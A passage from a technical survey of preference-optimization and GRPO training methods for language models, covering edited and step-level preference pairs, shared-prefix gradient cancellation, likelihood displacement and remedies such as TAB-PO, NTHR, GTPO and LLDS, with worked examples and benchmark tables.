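RISE reduced the number of wrong substitutions and omitted terms in Qwen's solutions, but DPO on complete solutions did not, which suggests that the edits taught Qwen to avoid specific kinds of error. Both kinds of training increased other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, which the edits do not target.

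Xu and colleagues also report that RISE beat Step-DPO by 4.1 points at 7 billion parameters, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen2. At 72 billion parameters, where both started from the Instruct version, Step-DPO scored 70.8% and RISE scored 69.8%.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, let the model produce the errors instead of writing them in. They cut a correct solution at a random step and sample new endings until one reaches a wrong answer. To make errors more common, they raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to a maximum of 1.4, where a token that is 100 times less likely than the best one at temperature 1 is only about 27 times less likely. Starting at a high temperature produced garbled text with no reasoning mistake to learn from.

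They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones and compared the result with DPO on a similar number of ordinary pairs:

| Starting model | MATH, SFT | MATH, DPO with equal data | MATH, Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, their own SFT | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

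The method also scored higher on GSM8K with all four models. Two of the MATH gains are too small to mean much alone, but the agreement across models supports a modest benefit. The two endings usually share little text after the cut, so the results support choosing where solutions split rather than using near-identical wording.

### Choosing errors from the model's own confusions

Fodeh and colleagues take more care than RISE to match inserted errors to real ones. Their method, Token-Adaptive Barrier Preference Optimization (TAB-PO), uses the correct JSON record as $y^+$ and makes most of the rejected records as follows:

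1. Run the SFT model on held-out texts, match its entries to the correct ones by the phrase they quote, and count how often it confuses each pair of labels.
2. Pick an entry to damage, favouring labels that the model often gets wrong. If a record's three labels have error counts of 30, 15 and 5, their entries have chances of about 60%, 30% and 10%.
3. Replace the label with a wrong one, in proportion to how often the model makes that confusion.

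Other edits delete an entry, add an unsupported one or change a link. For the sentence "GraphParser improves parsing", a correct record links GraphParser to parsing as something used for it, and a rejected record reverses that link. Every rejected record remains valid, with permitted labels and the right fields.

The formula for the diverging token shows why plausible errors are useful. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.40, a unit step raises the log-probability of the right label by 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001, so that the model hardly ever makes the error, the rise is only 0.05.

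### The barrier on uncertain tokens

Fodeh and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness on such pairs partly to gradient dilution, in which updates go toward brackets and field names. They also blame what they call preferred-token erosion, in which the probability of a correct token falls while the margin grows.

TAB-PO adds a term, the barrier, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|G|} \sum_{k \in G} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}) , \qquad G = \{k : \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}) < \tau\} .$$

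The set $G$ contains the tokens of $y^+$ to which the model currently gives a probability below $\tau$, and the term is zero when $G$ is empty. The main settings in the ablations are $\tau = 0.87$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The barrier is therefore an SFT term that skips tokens the model predicts confidently. It also applies to uncertain tokens in the shared prefix, where DPO's gradients cancel.

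The barrier counters erosion directly, but it leaves DPO's push on brackets and field names in place. It can only reduce their share of the total update by adding signal on other tokens. Because it selects tokens by the model's confidence, it can also act on a bracket the model is uncertain about, although in practice it was most active on labels, quoted phrases and links.

As with an ordinary SFT term, the barrier's share of the update grows with the margin. If two tokens are in $G$, then at a margin of zero the barrier doubles the upward push on each. At a margin of 20, DPO's weight is close to zero, and TAB-PO is almost entirely supervised training on uncertain tokens.

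### Results on PV-Miner and SciERC

The message-labelling task is called PV-Miner, and the one on scientific text is SciERC. Fodeh and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with three runs for each method. The table shows the change from the SFT model in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged over the six models:

| Task and measure | DPO | DPOP | IPO | TAB-PO |
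|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner, main label | −0.6 | −0.3 | −42.3 | +4.5 |
| PV-Miner, detailed label | +0.4 | +0.8 | −44.4 | +6.2 |
| PV-Miner, quoted phrase | +0.2 | +0.1 | −53.9 | +0.8 |
| SciERC, relations | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +7.9 |
| SciERC, mentions of the same thing | +1.5 | +2.1 | +1.7 | +10.1 |

Plain DPO hardly improved on SFT, even with errors chosen to match the model's own. IPO collapsed on PV-Miner, where Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 83.7 to 8.5 for the main label and from 88.6 to 11.0 for quoted phrases. This suggests that the model often stopped writing usable records. Fodeh and colleagues do not explain the collapse. On SciERC, IPO did about as well as DPO, so near-identical pairs alone cannot be the cause. Unsuitable settings for PV-Miner seem more likely.

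### Supervised signal or contrast

Without the barrier, TAB-PO is DPO, so if the DPO baseline used the same pairs and settings, nearly all of TAB-PO's gain depends on the barrier. No ablation uses the barrier without the preference loss, which would amount to further SFT on the correct records and might have done well. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 15.8 points on relations and 15.6 on quoted phrases in SciERC, so its SFT stage had probably left a lot unlearned.

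The rejected records seem to have some effect. Replacing the model's own confusions with errors written by experts lowered the average score by 0.75 points on PV-Miner and 1.26 on SciERC. Using three rejected records per text instead of one raised it by 3.12 and 0.55 points, respectively. But each extra pair repeats the same $y^+$, which also gives the barrier more training.

Dilution looks like the smaller of the two problems. In a separate test, Fodeh and colleagues gave extra weight to the tokens that decide whether a record is correct. This added between 0.1 and 1.5 points to TAB-PO's scores, much less than the barrier added to DPO's scores on most measures.

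In one ablation, setting $\tau = 0.25$ lowered the main-label score of Llama-3.2-3B on PV-Miner from 80.5 to 61.6, far below the 74.8 of plain DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the barrier being a simple safeguard, because covering fewer tokens should then give a score between 74.8 and 80.5. The barrier averages over the tokens in $G$, so a low threshold may concentrate its whole effect on a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Different settings for the DPO baseline could also explain the discrepancy.

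In RISE, however, the SFT term added little, and most of the improvement came from the contrast between the paired responses. The preferred responses may explain the difference. RISE uses solutions that the model wrote itself, so imitating them teaches it little, whereas TAB-PO uses annotated records that the model does not yet reproduce reliably.

*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on corrected responses alone is not enough. With minimally corrected pairs, SFT on $y^+$ also made $y^-$ more likely, which the paper calls the "pull-up" effect. It concludes that the model fails to separate the two responses at the point where they diverge.

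Only the probabilities at the diverging token, not the likelihood of the whole response, can show whether the model has become more likely to make the mistake. In the worked example with 50 suffix tokens, a unit SFT step on $y^+$ raises the log-probability of $y^+$ by 1.38 and that of $y^-$ by 3.58, but the log-probability of the wrong token falls by 0.42. The rise in $y^-$ comes entirely from the shared suffix.

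### Cross-entropy on the correction alone

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that edits responses but does not train on the contrast between the original and edited versions. It trains models to obey instructions about their reasoning, such as to reason in a given language or without commas. The model writes its reasoning, and an editor finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The editor is a script for simple rules and GPT-5 for others. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats up to ten times.

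The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log \pi_\theta$, on only the replacement text, which averages less than two tokens per correction. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the rest of its own text close to those of the original model. The model writes a new continuation after each correction, so the old suffix doesn't have to fit the changed word.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-32B. The offline version trains on a fixed set of corrections, and the online version keeps collecting new ones from the model in training. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers:

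| Training | Obeys trained instructions | Obeys new kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on the whole corrected text | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same corrected texts, so the large difference between them comes from the loss. If ten tokens in a 2,000-token text are corrections, averaging over the whole text gives each a weight of 1/2,000, while averaging over the corrections gives it 1/10. Supervised training therefore also dilutes the corrections when the loss is averaged over the whole text. The KL penalty also contributed. Without it, the offline version still followed 85% of the trained instructions but only 30% of the new kinds of instructions.

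Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO version, with the replacement as $y^+$ and the model's original words as $y^-$, but do not test it. Their results therefore show that a correction can work without contrast, but not whether adding contrast would improve it.

The gradients suggest that DPO might add little over cross-entropy at first. Suppose the model gives its original token a probability of 0.9 and the replacement 0.05. A unit cross-entropy step raises the replacement's logit by 0.95 and lowers the original's by 0.9, almost the same as DPO's +1 and −1. If the original token has a probability of only 0.3, cross-entropy lowers its logit by 0.3, while DPO still lowers it by 1. DPO therefore adds most when the mistake is one of several likely continuations. These experiments mostly concern format and style, where violations are easy to find, but an editor for mathematics would have to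 locate the error in the solution.

### When an edit teaches the wrong thing

The argument for edited pairs, which also underlies DCRM, is that they isolate the difference that matters. The comparison between revisions and answers written from scratch supports this argument, as does RISE's effect on particular kinds of error.

Editing a response isolates the intended difference only to the extent that the editor changes nothing else. CLAIR's editor, GPT-4-turbo, was instructed to make answers more engaging as well as more correct, so a model trained on CLAIR's pairs also learns a style. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's answers were 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 after DPO on pairs of sampled answers ranked by a judge.

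An artificial error can also be too easy to reject. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports DPO runs on medical multiple-choice questions with a random wrong option as $y^-$. Accuracy was 8 points below SFT for Phi-3-mini and 14 points below for Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 points above for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper attributes the losses to the random options, which provide little training signal if the model can already rule them out. This fits the small gain at the diverging token when the wrong answer is improbable, but the comparison varies the model, not the wrong options, so it cannot confirm the cause.

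Realistic errors may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the inserted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made in multiplication. For 70% of the solutions sampled from Qwen2.5, the insertion procedure had more than a 15% chance of producing the model's exact mistake. Training on these errors still did not teach the models to correct their own. The experiment concerned self-correction and did not use DPO, so it does not show that RISE or TAB-PO would fail in the same way. But it does show that training on inserted errors can fail to transfer to natural errors even when the two closely match.

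Another risk is that DPO penalizes the correct lines after an inserted error as well as the error itself. RISE avoids this by ending the pair at the step containing the error. A JSON record cannot be cut off there, because the remaining entries and brackets have to follow.

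## Shared text in reinforcement learning on groups of answers

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes new answers throughout training, and a reward determines which of them become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. It works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight.
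2. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtracting the group's mean reward $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. The update pushes the log-probability of every token in the answer up or down in proportion to $A_i$.

If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so an answer with the rarer outcome has the larger weight. A group whose answers all have the same reward contributes no gradient, as Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*.

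*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, including preamble and filler. If a wrong answer starts with five correct lines, GRPO penalizes all five. Whether those lines become less likely depends on the other answers in the group.

### When a shared prefix cancels

When a group consists of one correct and one wrong answer, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the first update points in the same direction as a DPO step. The gradients on a shared prefix cancel exactly, as they do in DPO. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) proves that opposite advantages on the same complete answer also give exactly opposite logit gradients, at least until the model has changed enough for clipping to matter.

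In a larger group, the advantages still add up to zero, so a prefix that every answer shares cancels whatever the numbers of correct and wrong answers. If only some answers share the prefix, its net weight is the sum of their advantages. For a group of eight with two correct answers, this gives:

| Correct answers with the prefix | Wrong answers with the prefix | Net weight on each prefix token |
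|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −1.15 |

In the second row, one correct and one wrong answer share the prefix. In DPO, the prefix's contributions to the gradient would cancel. Here, the update pushes the prefix's probability up, because half the answers that start with it are correct, compared with a quarter of the whole group.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general rule that the net weight on a shared prefix is the number of answers that share it, times the difference between their mean reward and the group's mean reward, divided by $\sigma$. GRPO therefore gives different steps different credit once the contributions of all answers are added together. In a training run with groups of six answers, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some shared prefix, although a single shared first token counts as one.

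In one of their examples, three of six answers begin with the tokens JKL and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three answers each have a reward of 0.5. The mean reward is 0.33 after JKL and 0.42 overall, so each token of JKL has an advantage of −0.22, counted once for each of the three answers. As a result, the best answer, JKLM, loses probability on its first three tokens. The current model does worse than average after JKL, so this loss is not an error in itself, but it can make a rare good answer harder to reinforce.

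The proposed remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it, which changes the contribution's size but not its sign. The weights on the four tokens of JKLM then add up to +0.89 instead of −0.44. In a small test, GPT-2 had to find the best path through a tree where other paths with the same first step had negative rewards. In one setting, by the end of training, it chose the best path 75% of the time with λ-GRPO and never with GRPO.

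The method also raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks, from 48.4% with GRPO to 55.8%. The model scored 51.8% before training, so part of the gain comes from avoiding the drop under GRPO. With a KL penalty, the gain was 3.5 points for Qwen, and a small Llama model lost 0.2 points.

### Length, clipping and separate updates

The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a shared prefix has less weight in a longer answer, as it does under SimPO. *GTPO* (Simoni, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) notes that training can therefore penalize a useful prefix when the correct answers are longer than the wrong ones. A common variant avoids this by dividing all contributions by the total number of tokens in the group.

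Clipping affects the gradient when training makes several updates on the same answers. Let $\gamma$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a limit of 20%, GRPO drops the gradient from a token in a correct answer once $\gamma$ exceeds 1.2, and from a token in a wrong answer once $\gamma$ is below 0.8. Suppose other updates have raised a shared prefix token to $\gamma = 1.3$. The correct answer no longer pushes the token's probability up, but the wrong answer still pushes it down. The net gradient is $-1.3\,g$, which moves the probability back towards its earlier value.

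Splitting a group across updates also breaks the cancellation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, point out that most training software divides a batch at random into several updates. A correct answer may then raise the probability of the shared prefix in one update, and a wrong answer may lower it in a later one, after the model has changed.

A GRPO counterpart of step-level pairs starts all answers from the same prefix. *SRPO*, the method in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), does this and masks the prefix out of the loss. With equal token weights, the prefix's gradients would cancel even without the mask. But the mask also reduces the token count that the loss is divided by, so the tokens after the prefix count for more. *Z-1* (2026) reports that a robot arm trained with a similar design learned to turn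 on a tap more reliably than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Correct answers that hardly become more likely

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether GRPO also causes likelihood displacement. They sampled eight answers to each math question from three models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers.

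For some questions, the correct answers became barely more likely, and for others they became less likely. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers, the gains in likelihood were often several times larger. Each update used a single question, so interference from other questions cannot explain the result, although it might in the DPO sentiment experiment.

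The likelihood of the correct answers rose least when the wrong ones were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format, which fits the idea that similar text causes the problem. But on one model, the likelihood of some correct answers rose less without the penalty. Training that model without the penalty also lowered its average on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, so a larger rise in likelihood did not produce a better model.

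Deng and colleagues extend the CHES score to groups of answers to predict which questions are affected. Their version keeps the coefficients that CHES replaces with 1, so predictable tokens count for little. They ranked 57 questions for one model and 47 for another. Of the ten questions with the smallest or most negative changes, the score's top ten included five for the first model and six for the second, while about two would be expected by chance. They did not compare the score with edit distance or length.

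### How NTHR chooses tokens

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), weakens the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that do the most harm to correct ones. For a token $t$ in a wrong answer, the score is

$$s_t = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{ik,t}\,\langle h^+_{ik}, h^-_t \rangle ,$$

where the sums cover every token $k$ of every correct answer $i$. The coefficient $\alpha$ compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions, and the inner product compares their hidden embeddings. If only the output matrix is trainable, the score is the inner product of the token's gradient with the summed gradients of the correct answers.

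NTHR then computes the average token score of each correct answer in the same way, and sets the threshold to the lowest average times a constant. It multiplies the penalty on every wrong-answer token that scores above the threshold by a factor below 1. Dutulescu and colleagues call NTHR the method closest in intent to GAW-PO.

In the earlier worked example with 50 suffix tokens, each suffix token in the wrong answer scores 0.08 and the wrong token itself scores −0.42. If the constant is 1, the threshold is 0.03, so NTHR keeps the penalty on the wrong token and reduces it on the suffix. A shared prefix token with a probability of 0.6 would score between 0.16 and 0.32, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. That is above the threshold, so NTHR would reduce its penalty too, which leaves a net upward push on the prefix's probability.

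In the single-question test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens consistently increased the gains of correct answers. Removing it from the same number of random tokens had only a modest effect. The researchers then trained models normally and compared benchmark scores:

| Model and training data | Average of five, GRPO | Average of five, NTHR | MATH500, GRPO | MATH500, NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
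| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7% | 12.7% | 33.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0% | 28.5% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1% | 41.9% | 71.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8% | 39.6% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9% | 36.3% | 66.6% | 65.6% |

The average rose in all five runs, but two small tests strongly influence it. The 3B model's gain comes entirely from five more correct answers on the AMC competition problems and one more on AIME. The benchmark comparison also lacks the random-token control, so a weaker overall penalty could explain some of the improvement.

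### GTPO and conflicting updates

GTPO, a method from Simoni and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. It treats a token as a conflict token if it appears at the same position, counted from the start or the end, in at least one answer with a positive advantage and at least one with a negative advantage. GTPO selects only continuous runs of these tokens at the beginnings and ends of answers, which often contain formatting tags. It gives the selected tokens a weight of 0 in answers with negative advantages and 2 in answers with positive advantages.

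They argue that the doubling preserves the total strength of the signal. But a prefix shared by one correct and one wrong answer has a net weight of zero under GRPO and +2 under GTPO, so the change adds supervised training on shared text. The worked example shows what this does to the suffix:

| Method | Each suffix token in the correct answer | Whole correct answer | Whole wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
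| GRPO | −0.06 | −2.20 | −13.20 |
| NTHR, with selected penalties removed | +0.02 | +1.80 | +2.80 |
| GTPO | +0.04 | +2.80 | +6.80 |

Both remedies raise the log-probability of the wrong answer more than that of the correct one, as an SFT step on the correct answer does. The log-probability of the wrong token still falls by 1.20 in every row.

GTPO also penalizes uncertain predictions. If a model starts out confident, GTPO discards answers with high average entropy, a measure of that uncertainty. When trained on school mathematics with only the conflict weights, Llama 8B did better than it did with GRPO for about 2,500 steps, then deteriorated and did worse. Adding only entropy control to GRPO made it more stable, but the full method did best.

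The largest reported gain is on AMC problems, where the model solved 5% at least once in 64 attempts after GRPO and 80% after GTPO. Supervised training reached 72.5%, so most of that gap is due to the GRPO run failing. When the same model was trained on MATH, the scores were 70% for GRPO and 82.5% for GTPO.

### Cancellation as a source of credit

Cheng and colleagues consider cancellation useful. They measured token probabilities before and after single GRPO updates and found that nearly half moved against the sign of the token's advantage. This mostly stopped when they trained only on correct answers. They attribute these reversals to the strong effect that identical tokens have on one another when the model predicts both with low confidence. Opposing pushes cancel on text that correct and wrong answers share, which leaves more of the update on tokens typical of correct answers.

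Two results support this. Training only on correct answers mainly reinforced template and formatting tokens, while GRPO shifted the gains towards words that connect steps of reasoning. In sampled completions, tokens whose probability rose contributed more to success than those whose probability fell.

The most direct test is to keep all answers to a question in the same update. This raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 33.7% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from 49.1% to 50.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Also balancing the numbers of correct and wrong answers raised the averages to 45.0%, 36.1% and 50.8%, in the same order. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained the most, is again a model whose ordinary GRPO run collapsed.

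These results seem to conflict with GTPO, which raises the probability of shared text instead of letting its gradients cancel. The rewards may explain the difference. Simoni and colleagues reward correct formatting, so reinforcing shared tags helps, whereas Cheng and colleagues reward only the final result. Both approaches avoid a net penalty on shared text. *TTPO* (2026) applies GRPO only to answers that disagree with the majority, so no correct answers offset the penalties on valid steps in those answers. It therefore penalizes only half the tokens, mainly improbable ones.

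### Collapse in search agents

Search-R1 trains a model to answer questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. GRPO training in this setting often collapses. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that the likelihood of correct answers first stagnated, then declined slowly from about step 60 while the reward still rose. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training failed.

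By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. Deng and colleagues argue that penalizing these good searches contributes to the decline. Direct penalties alone cannot explain it if the searches are identical. Suppose five of ten answers are correct, and all five begin with the same search as three of the wrong ones. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, so the shared search has a net weight of +2. The decline must therefore involve indirect effects, such as penalties on differently worded queries with similar embeddings. Their theorem also requires wrong answers to have low probability, as they often do after the model reads unfamiliar search results.

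Their remedy, LLDS, penalizes falls in token probability in answers with zero or positive advantage, but only when the search or reply containing the token becomes less likely as a whole. It prevented collapse in all four models and raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | With LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
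| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

A version with a weaker penalty on final answers scored 44.0% with the first model. The paper reports this as a 45.2% relative improvement, but the improvement calculated from the scores is 41%. The GRPO scores are for the best checkpoints before collapse in the original Search-R1 paper, and those runs allowed four turns instead of three. The stable training curves are therefore stronger evidence than the exact gains. They show that preventing falls in likelihood can prevent collapse, but they don't show that shared text caused the falls.

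### Which DPO results carry over

The algebra of shared prefixes and suffixes also applies to reinforcement learning on groups of answers, with advantages replacing DPO's equal weights. Experiments in both settings also support the link between similar embeddings and small likelihood gains. Three differences limit how far other DPO results apply.

First, GRPO's wrong answers come from a recent version of the model, so they are rarely as improbable as a rejected response from another source, which should weaken the squeezing effect. Second, GRPO has no sigmoid weight that shrinks as the margin grows. It stops penalizing a wrong answer when the model no longer writes it. Third, GRPO's later samples can show where lost probability went, while DPO on fixed pairs has no such feedback. If training on "No" and "Never" made "Yes" more likely, the model would start to answer "Yes", and the reward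 could correct it.

None of these GRPO experiments tested whether displacement makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. They also did not vary the amount or position of shared text while keeping the rest of the answers the same, so they do not show whether edit distance predicts harm in GRPO. The likelihood and benchmark tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly covered mathematics and factual questions.
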